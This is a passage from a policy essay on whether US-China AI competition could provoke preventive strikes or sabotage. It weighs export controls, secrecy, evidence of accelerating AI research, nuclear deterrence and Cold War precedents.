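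American policy has more effect on what China would lose in a war. Destroying TSMC's plants would hurt Chinese industry less if China were already unable to buy their chips. Pham and Scholten conclude that export controls have reduced what Beijing would lose by escalating over Taiwan, because the controls forced it to replace foreign suppliers in peacetime. They still expect the chip supply network to deter an invasion as long as China needs ASML's machines and American design software. They recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, so that China can still gain something from good behaviour.

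They acknowledge that their advice depends on the risk of war being spread over many years. If an invasion were likely soon, a technological edge now could be worth more than China's continued dependence later. They also expect deterrence to weaken as China becomes self-sufficient. The domestic factories that give Beijing hope of catching up in AI would also leave it with less to lose from a war over Taiwan.

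A switch that disables Taiwan's chip factories deters an invader who wants to use them, but not one who would be content to see them stop. American developers depend on TSMC's chips, so if China gets none of the advanced ones, destroying or blockading the factories would mainly hurt the United States. A lagging state trying to slow American AI might find this more attractive than bombing data centres on American soil. The effect would be gradual, because American companies would keep the chips they already had, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel are building plants in America. China would also lose the ordinary Taiwanese chips that its manufacturers still buy.

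Chips are only a small part of what a war would put at risk. Copeland thought that sanctions as large as those against Russia would devastate China's economy, and that awareness of this was already a major deterrent. Grinberg (2026), in *The paradox of wartime commerce*, disputes the common assumption that trade stops when war begins. If Beijing expected to keep much of its trade during a war, the threat of losing it would deter Beijing less than Copeland thought. Advanced chips would still be among the first things the United States and its allies stopped selling to an enemy.

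One possible compromise is to sell China chips but not the means of making them. Copeland suggested in 2022 that China should keep receiving Taiwan's chips even if it can't get the Dutch machines. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (Pottinger, 2023) considers a similar "jet-engine strategy", which would restrict tools and subsystems to prolong China's reliance on imports. Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, is interested in that reliance as a source of pressure, but it would also give China more to lose from a war. The drawback for Washington is that every advanced chip it lets China buy also helps Chinese companies train better models.

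Copeland, Triolo, and Pham and Scholten all think that cutting China off from chips makes a war over Taiwan more likely. None of them shows that chips would matter more to Beijing than its political aims or its fear of fighting the United States. Losing access to TSMC is more likely to remove one of Beijing's reasons for caution than to give it sufficient reason to invade.

### What secrecy hides

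Secrecy makes a leader's models harder to copy and can also keep a rival from knowing how far behind it is. These effects don't always occur together, as the table shows.

| What the leading developer does | How a rival could copy the model | How a rival could learn what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| sells access to the public | distillation or theft | by testing it |
| announces the model but restricts it | theft | from published results |
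| keeps its existence secret | theft | through espionage |

Claude Mythos Preview belongs in the middle row. Chinese officials could read about its hacking skills but could not test it, and Chinese companies could not distil it. This combination seems likely to cause alarm, and in 2026 Beijing complained about both the danger and the exclusion. If Anthropic had told nobody about the model, Chinese officials might have worried less until they found out.

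Complete secrecy can prevent an attack or provoke one, depending on how large the lagging state believes the leader's hidden lead is. Suppose the state thinks its chance of catching up is 80% if the lead is small and 10% if it is large. As before, an open strike is worthwhile when that chance is below 25%. If the state knew the size of the lead, it would attack only if the lead were large. Under complete secrecy, it has to average the two chances, weighted by how likely it thinks each size is. A trusting government that is 70% confident the lead is small estimates a 59% chance of catching up, so it holds back even if the lead is large. A suspicious government that gives a small lead only a 20% chance estimates 24%, so it attacks even if the lead is small.

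Secrecy therefore protects a leader when its rival is trusting and far behind, but it can put the leader at risk when the rival is suspicious and close. Triolo expects suspicion to be the greater problem. He argues that as American companies develop their best models in secret, other governments, including allies, will find it harder to judge how close anyone is to AGI. Beijing or Washington might then act on the belief that the other is ahead, whether or not it is. He considers the risk worse when developers work closely with their governments and the two sides aren't talking.

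Good security also causes a problem for a government that relies on sabotage to prevent a rival's dominance. Delaney observes that people who favour mutual sabotage as a deterrent should not want AI companies to reach level 5, the highest level of security. With weaker security, each state can see more of its rival's projects and is more likely to succeed with cyberattacks, so it has less need for missiles. A company that shut out Chinese hackers completely might leave Beijing to choose between accepting American dominance and using open force.

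This recommendation is uncomfortable because the same weakness would let spies steal the weights. A fast follower would welcome that opportunity and would have less reason to attack. But stolen weights could give dangerous abilities to a government that might misuse them or fail to guard the weights from others. Level 4 is a partial compromise because the strongest intelligence agencies would still have some chance of getting in. However, a company could not control which agencies succeeded or what they did once inside.

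Delaney gives different advice to people who would rather see the United States race ahead. He says they should protect data centres, threaten severe retaliation, and try to convince China that America will not use its lead to crush it. He advises both groups to support research on verification, the methods states could use to check what a rival is doing with AI. Inspectors who could measure a training run without seeing the weights would let a lagging state learn how far behind it is without helping it to catch up. That could prevent attacks based on exaggerated fears, but a state that confirmed it was hopelessly behind would have a clearer reason to attack.

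## What happens if AI progress becomes too fast to follow?

A state that is six months behind today could still be six months behind in three years but in much more danger, because the leader could achieve far more in six months than it does now if AI takes over much of the work of AI research.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

AI researchers think of a change to how a model learns, write the code, test it on chips and use the result to choose the next change. A model that can do some of this work speeds up the cycle and helps produce a better model, which speeds it up again. Companies can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, so they can expand the work without hiring and training people.

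Suppose a lagging state stays exactly six months behind the leader. If some measure of capability doubles every *D* months, the leader's capability is always 2^(6/*D*) times the lagging state's.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times |
| 3.5 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

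In every row the follower reaches each level six months after the leader. Only the pace differs.

The rows for 7 and 3.5 months use real estimates from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but its newer estimate for recent models is about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a follower six months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long as the leader can. This doesn't necessarily make the leader three times as powerful, because the ability to complete longer tasks may bring either little or great military benefit.

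Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. That would be ten times the normal pace, so a six-month lag would leave a follower as far behind as a five-year lag does now.

### Why the lag itself might grow or shrink

The table assumes that the follower moves through each stage as quickly as the leader did. A follower with fewer chips probably couldn't. It might also lose its best source of help, because a company whose model is very good at AI research has a strong reason to keep it for its own use. Followers could not then distil the model, and those that had kept up mainly by copying would slow down just as the leader sped up.

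Theft late in the process could undo all this. If capability doubles every month, a follower six months behind has a model 1/64 as capable as the leader's. Stealing month-old weights would cut the leader's advantage from 64 times to 2, and the follower could start using the stolen model for research. But the benefit fades just as quickly, so the follower would need to keep its access to the leader's network during the months when the leader guards it most closely. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects that other states won't be far behind the United States by default, because AI companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers. He thinks the main limit on those states will be a shortage of compute for adapting and running the models.

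The lag would also shrink if the leader chose to slow down. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits on their models' capabilities and not exceed them until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use. Spies could steal these methods, or employees could leak them, which would help followers catch up. A company that broke the limit, or waited until it was relaxed, could also use them to leap forward. A lagging state might therefore welcome an American pause but still worry about how it would end.

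### Is AI progress speeding up?

Some of the best evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's work. As Lorica summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers spent 11 weeks studying test results for released and unreleased models, records of compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain this. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

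That estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to automate than the rest of research. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

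In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's tests of public models are consistent with this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the skills that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

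OpenAI has released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

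That looks like the start of a takeoff, but it may have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the line is steep because OpenAI is making up for delayed progress, and it should flatten again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of test data is small.

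Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and noted that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. So a sevenfold change in the loss trend need not mean a sevenfold change in what models can do. Broad capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), which describes a METR research note from December.

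The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, has a similar doubt about the finding at Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, and found it in three of four measures. On the fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, progress was steady throughout.

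Progress has therefore sped up, probably by about a factor of two, and AI is probably contributing. It is much less clear whether this speed-up is leading to further ones. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a follower six months behind trails by 7 points. If the pace doubles once, the same six-month lag becomes a 14-point gap and stays there. If the pace keeps doubling, the gap keeps growing, and even a short lag will leave the follower far behind before long.

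### The case for diminishing returns

Better AI speeds up research, but research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. In a simple model, each doubling of AI capability doubles the speed of research but requires *k* times as much research as the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before.

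| *k* | Months taken by the first four doublings | Leader's advantage after three years, with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 1.3 times |

With *k* at 1.5, progress would become infinitely fast after four years, but something would limit it first, such as a shortage of chips or the time that large experiments take. With *k* at 2.4, AI still does more and more of the research, yet progress slows down and the follower gets closer. A small difference in *k* therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and nobody knows the value of *k*.

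OpenAI's loss data offer some support for diminishing returns. Mowshowitz points out that, by that measure, GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. Gains from pretraining had nearly stopped, but OpenAI's models kept improving through reinforcement learning, and then pretraining recovered too. Current evidence leans against an imminent slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that more speed-ups will follow the latest one.

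Even if software advances very quickly, other capabilities may not. Fearon expects a delay in putting an AI's ideas to military use, partly because this involves thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests and private information. No amount of computing power removes either obstacle. Such diminishing returns would protect a lagging state's territory more than they would protect its computer networks.

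### The timing problem

A state that expects to catch up in AI can wait. If it thinks it is about to lose that chance, it has a reason to attack first, even before it is sure the chance is gone.

The earlier example of an open strike shows why. The strike had a cost of 15 and, with a 40% chance of success, a benefit of 20(1 − *p*), where *p* was the chance of catching up in time. Suppose a lagging state will learn within six months whether its rival's progress is running away. Its leaders think there is an 80% chance that it is. They would have a 10% chance of catching up if it is, and a 70% chance if it isn't. Their overall chance, *p*, is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, so a strike today has a net value of 20 × 0.78 − 15 = 0.6.

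If the strike would work equally well in six months, the leaders should wait. They would then attack only if the news was bad, which is worth 0.8 × (20 × 0.9 − 15) = 2.4, and would avoid a pointless war if it was good. But suppose a runaway AI would help the rival defend itself, halving the strike's chance of success. A strike in six months would then bring a benefit of only 10 × 0.9 = 9, less than the 15 lost by fighting, so the leaders would no longer launch it. Waiting would be worth nothing, and they would do better to attack today, even though they see a one-in-five chance that the danger isn't real.

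Covert sabotage would still be the better choice for a state that could manage it, as in the earlier examples. Sabotage has the same timing problem, because a rival with much better AI would be better at finding intruders.

Delaney argues that the speed of takeoff determines whether there is a moment to act. China may not notice a takeoff that is too fast until it is too late, and one that is too slow may never give the United States a decisive advantage. In between, a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. He thinks a sudden jump would be surprising, given how steady progress has been. If he is right, a takeoff is most likely to fall in this dangerous middle range.

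Even then, Beijing would have trouble choosing when to attack. Delaney notes that no single event makes an AI project intolerable as a nuclear launch does. The United States could add compute and enlarge its training runs little by little, so that no step seemed worth a war. Even AI that improves itself would not provide a clear threshold, because the shift from helping researchers to replacing them is gradual. But Delaney argues that vague limits can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if intruders faced no consequences. China could also show where its limits lie by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate.

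Without a threshold, a government could keep putting off a decision or panic over an ambiguous sign. OpenAI's loss chart, for example, could look like the beginning of a takeoff to a worried official in Beijing and like the end of OpenAI's problems with pretraining to a relaxed one.

A state that was losing hope of catching up might also rush to deploy its own AI. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who each decide when to deploy an AGI that could cause a global disaster. The disaster would hurt both players whichever of them caused it, so waiting protects neither, and both deploy too early however severe the disaster would be. This result assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Tan finds that sharing the prize can remove the pressure to rush. A fast follower gets a share without anyone's permission, so the pressure should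 grow as following becomes harder. Tan's players cannot attack each other, but a real state would have to compare rushing with sabotage.

### Is a long wait more dangerous than a fast race?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the 2025 volume she wrote with colleagues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. States can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, because progress is hidden in code, data and private computer clusters. When they can't tell how strong a rival is or what it intends, they tend to assume the worst, and striking early can seem rational. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long time for mistakes. She concludes that moving faster might be safer, as long as governments can see one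 another's progress. She also hopes that AGI, once it exists, will help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

Brundage takes the opposite view in the same volume. He thinks rapid progress is dangerous because it pushes companies and governments to neglect safety and leaves no time to manage a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. Brundage argues that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and that a point of no return could seem very close. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening.

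Kreps's argument requires speed to shorten the ambiguous period by more than it raises the annual risk of war, and Brundage thinks the opposite is true. As a hypothetical example, if the period lasts 20 years and has a 3% risk of war each year, the total risk is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. A race that ended in two years would be safer if its annual risk were below about 26%.

Brundage has the better argument on the narrower question of whether a lagging state attacks. A long, uncertain period at least gives that state time to try to catch up, while a very fast one takes away its main alternative to force. Kreps also assumes more openness than exists. She asks for published test results, information about compute and other signs that rivals can track. OpenAI's release of its loss figures is a step in that direction, but American companies have also withheld strong models, and METR could not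 publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Fast progress without openness would create both the danger that worries Kreps and the one that worries Brundage.

Kreps's case is stronger if the leading state's advantage turns out to be small. Years of rumours about a decisive lead could then cause a war even though no such lead existed, and reaching AGI quickly and visibly would end the rumours.

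### What would still restrain a state that had given up?

A state with nuclear weapons would not be helpless, even if it had no hope of catching up in AI. Fearon argues that superintelligence could not make it safe to invade such a state, because there are limits that no intelligence can overcome. One limit is randomness, since an AI can't know the result of a general's private coin toss between two plans before the order goes out. Another is missing information, since an attacker must find every submarine, truck and hidden store at once to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be impossible for any computer, and that the defender can make it harder still with cheap decoys.

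An attacker could instead try the obvious alternative of hacking the weapons' control systems. To prevent this, Fearon suggests isolating those systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Delaney mentions a more exotic attack, in which swarms of tiny drones block missile launchers with small explosions, but he thinks dozens of warheads might survive and the victim would probably fire them.

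Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear states it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely overthrow its government. A China that had lost the AI race would be in a far stronger position than North Korea. It could choose not to attack American data centres and still expect to resist if Washington later threatened its survival.

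After the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defences, Russia feared for its nuclear deterrent. It began to develop weapons that such defences can't stop, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, but did not attack American missile defence sites. This is encouraging, but Russia had many years to respond, and a state facing a very fast AI takeoff might not. A government can disperse its launchers and keep bombers in the air within days, but new submarines or torpedoes take years to build. The leading state would also need time to build its new weapons, so the danger to the follower depends on which side finishes first.

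Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do, or how soon it arrives, than on what leaders believe about it. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a leader who believes a rival will soon be capable of one may attack. The people best placed to shape such beliefs often have an interest in exaggerating. Mueller notes that AI companies attract investment by promising dramatic results, and that the American government has a small voice by comparison. He advises the state ahead in the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI if its rival is insecure.

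Mueller is not especially pessimistic, though, because wars between states are rare even though states have always had reasons to hate and fear one another. He sees no reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. A sudden takeoff is the event most likely to convince them.

Rendall and colleagues consider whether a state would risk nuclear war over a rival's AI programme. An attack might not eliminate the programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. Training a model kills nobody, so a government would struggle to explain to its people why stopping it was worth a war. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis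 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and they think a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage.

In the Cuban missile crisis, American aircraft had photographed the missiles, President Kennedy could say exactly what he wanted removed, and the Soviet Union could ship it home. A demand that a rival end its intelligence explosion would be harder to make and verify. The state making it would have to prove that an intelligence explosion was happening, define what the rival must stop, and check that it had stopped. Without a way to do this, even a rival that wanted to back down might not be able to show that it had. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to strike in a crisis. For a nuclear state that has fallen hopelessly behind, a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, may therefore be more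 dangerous than a calm decision to bomb data centres.

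## Does a follower close behind give the leading state a reason to attack?

If the Chinese and American governments both expect China to match American AI within a year, China can wait, but the United States has only a year left to use its advantage or defend it. In Powell's account of preventive war, the state whose power is about to decline is the one with a reason to fight. A leader with a close follower fits that description, even while its own AI keeps improving.

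Some powerful Americans already talk as if only the winner of the AI race will matter. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. People who think this way may regard a tie with China as a defeat.

### What a leader loses when a rival catches up

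The earlier calculation can be turned around to describe the leader's choice. The lagging state gained from an attack if *s*(1 − *p*)*qL* > *c*, where *p* was its chance of catching up in time. The leader worries about the opposite outcome, so it gains from an attack if

*spM* > *c*.

*M* is how much better off the leader would be alone in front than level with its rival, and *s* and *c* now describe the leader's attack. Suppose *M* is 40, which is less than the 50 (*qL*) at stake for the lagging state because losing dominance over others is not as bad as being dominated by them. If attacks are as effective and as costly as before, the thresholds are as follows.

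| | Lagging state gains if *p* is | Leader gains if *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Open strike | below 0.25 | above 0.94 |
| Covert sabotage | below 0.8 | above 0.25 |

If the follower has an even chance of catching up, neither state gains from an open strike, but both gain from sabotage. That resembles the first of Root's games, in which the United States and China sabotage each other.

The result depends heavily on *M*, which mostly reflects what the leading state wants. If a government only wants to avoid being dominated, its *M* is close to zero and it has no reason to attack a rival for catching up. *M* is large if the government wants to dominate, or if it expects a rival that catches up to then overtake it.

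A leading state can reasonably fear being overtaken if the follower does its own research, since a follower that has cut its lag from two years to two months has been moving faster than the leader. The fear is less reasonable if the follower depends on distillation and theft, which cannot put it ahead by themselves. American complaints about China focus on copying, but independent Chinese research gives the United States more to fear in the long run.

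### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged war unlikely, but thought a state more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, a broader category that includes strikes too limited to count as a war.

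At first sight, the lagging state seems to have more reason to attack than the leading one. Clark quotes a passage saying that a state's leaders might "roll the iron dice" if AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and if they thought they could attack without setting off a general war. That sounds like the position of a state about to lose the race. A state with a monopoly on AGI has much less to fear from its rival's success, at least at first.

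But the monopolist may have much better means, because AGI could change three of the four variables in their framework. An attack could be more effective, because AGI might help to find targets and break into networks. It could also do less harm to the attacker, if AGI improved the attacker's defences. And the shift in power would be easier to foresee, because a government that already has AGI knows that it works and roughly what it can do, while a government trying to stop a rival's first AGI has to risk a war based on a forecast.

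In the example, suppose AGI raises the chance that the leader's strike succeeds from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowers its cost from 15 to 8. With *M* still at 40, the strike becomes worthwhile once the follower has about a 29% chance of catching up, compared with 94% before AGI. The lagging state's own attacks would probably become less effective. So around the time the leader reaches AGI, the danger shifts from an attack by the lagging state to an attack by the leader.

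The cost might hardly fall, though, if the follower has nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that even superintelligence could not reliably disarm a nuclear state, an American strike on China would remain extremely risky. With the cost at 15 and the chance of success at 0.7, the threshold is about 54%. A monopolist could much more easily use force against a country without nuclear weapons, or secretly sabotage China's programme.

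Being close behind also gives the follower some protection. A state two months behind might have AGI before the leader had finished testing its own, let alone planned an attack. A follower five years behind would hardly seem urgent. The leader may be most tempted to attack a follower one or two years behind, which is near enough to be worrying and far enough back to be stopped. This assumes there is a clear moment when one state has AGI and the other does not. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, who separates the period before AGI from the period of monopoly, warns that the phases might blur if nobody can observe AGI's arrival.

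In Clark's summary, a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and believes the technology is immensely powerful. The sentence he is explaining does not specify which side would attack, but his reading fits the finding about monopolies.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb, and this is the only real case of a great power with a monopoly on a technology that looked decisive. It is weaker evidence than it seems that a leading state would not attack a close follower, because American analysts thought the monopoly had years left when it ended. No president had to decide what to do knowing that it was about to end. An American government today can track a rival's progress by reading its models' test scores on the day they come out.

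### Why neither superpower struck China's nuclear programme

The US government expected China to build a nuclear bomb, and in 1963 its military planners considered stopping it with sabotage, raids by Nationalist forces from Taiwan or air strikes. That July, President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest in either.

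In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the question in more detail and advised against an attack. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power too little to justify the political costs and military risks. Bombing the known plants would delay China by perhaps four or five years, and the Americans could not be sure they had found them all. Their information was poor enough that they wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium instead of enriched uranium.

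In September 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They kept open the option of attacking China's nuclear plants if the two countries were fighting for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

Five years later the Soviet Union also raised the possibility of attacking China's nuclear facilities. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Nixon administration let it be known that it would not welcome one. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport, and border talks began the next month. Historians disagree about whether Moscow seriously intended to strike or was threatening to do so to get China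 to negotiate. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, so if an attack had missed a few weapons, China could have used them to destroy a Soviet city. An attack could also have led to a long land war with the most populous country in the world.

These decisions are mildly reassuring about a leading state's willingness to accept a new rival. But China's first bomb, in 1964, left it far behind a country with thousands of them, so *M* in the formula was small. If American leaders believed that a Chinese AGI would end their advantage altogether, they might not reach Johnson's conclusion.

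His point about delay is also weaker for AI. A delay of four or five years would have made little difference to the nuclear balance, because the United States had no plan to use the time to gain permanent control over China. A leader who thought AI would bring dominance within two years could see great value in delaying a rival by even one year. The decision to leave the plants alone unless a war broke out for other reasons seems more likely to apply again. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, data centres would be an obvious target for both.

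### Preparing to stop China, or to copy it

In an August 2026 report for CNAS, Stokes recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might try to prevent a Chinese AGI. He lists diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force as options to examine. Military force includes strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI, possibly before China has finished developing it.

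Stokes has in mind a scenario in which China makes a sudden breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robotics and embodied AI, and overtakes the United States by a route that American companies had neglected. Officials would then need to know which facilities mattered, which weapons could destroy them and how likely the strikes were to start a general war. At an online event the following week, he said agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such steps.

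He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China reaches AGI first. He thinks China's alleged record of theft would justify this legally and morally, but cautions that it has been decades since American intelligence was organised to collect technological secrets.

If American spies could steal a Chinese AGI within months, the United States would be a fast follower, and China's monopoly would be too short to be worth a war. Bombing might also destroy the systems the spies were trying to copy. But Stokes gives the American government some reason to doubt its spies, and if it did, it would find it harder to rule out force. So the earlier reasoning about lagging states applies to Washington as well as Beijing.

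William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness" and warned that it could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He is right to object to a strike, but his objection doesn't necessarily apply to an exercise, because officials who play through an attack on China might well discover how badly it would go, as the planners of the 1960s did on paper.

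Another argument for restraint in Stokes's report is that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. He writes that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military power and influence without giving up too much, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. If he is right, the United States would usually have time to respond to a Chinese AGI without bombing it. Participants in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave its first owner a durable advantage. Without that judgment, officials would have no good basis for deciding whether to strike.

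However, a Chinese official who reads that an American think tank is considering strikes on unfinished projects has a new reason to disperse the data centres and hide progress. Washington would then know less about how close China was when deciding whether to strike.

### Could a leader live with a level rival?

A leading state could also try to reduce what it would lose from a tie. Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He does not expect promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other so little. The plan centres on making American society and its AI industry hard to cripple, by dispersing and hardening targets, improving cybersecurity and keeping the ability to retaliate.

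Mazarr thinks the United States should keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind. He speaks of "staying even in AI progress", while many American politicians speak of winning. A country that aims only to stay even does not need to respond when a rival draws level. Mazarr also expects AI to advance faster in some fields than in others, so China might be ahead in robotics and behind in software for years, with no single day on which it caught up.

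*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller) starts from a similar view of the danger. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whoever reached AGI first. The strategy explicitly does not aim to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, when the two superpowers were roughly level for decades and each one's safety depended on surviving an attack.

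In the formula, resilience lowers *M*. If the United States can withstand whatever a Chinese AGI might do, it is nearly as safe level with China as ahead. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also makes resilience and risk management central to competing in AI. But none of these proposals helps much if the leader wants dominance for its own sake, because it would lose something in a tie however safe it was.

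Making American data centres more resilient would also leave Beijing less able to slow a runaway American project, and let Washington attack with less fear of a response in kind. The American promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes is meant to address this, but it is doubtful that Beijing would believe it. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect American intentions to become more aggressive as the United States nears dominance, whatever the current government says.

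They also answer those who think reassurance benefits only China. They argue that a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging for the United States even if it probably won, so reassurance would make the United States safer too. They cite points in the Cold War when the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war. They also mention an idea they attribute to Hendrycks and colleagues, that AI capabilities could be deliberately kept balanced between countries. On that view, having a rival close behind is useful to the leader because it removes the rival's reason for sabotage.

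Most American policy tries to slow the follower rather than attack it. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies are close behind only because of their talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation. A leading state that believes this can hope to widen its lead peacefully, most obviously by tightening export controls.

*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) offers some theoretical support for using economic barriers instead of force. It models a declining power that can either keep a trade barrier against a rising one or go to war. The barrier is costly and does not change how fast the rival rises, but it shrinks the resources the two states are dividing, and so may reduce what the declining power could gain by fighting. Chip controls are also meant to slow the rival down, which makes them more attractive to the leader and, as Copeland's argument suggests, more alarming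 to the target.

### Does a short lag make war less likely overall?

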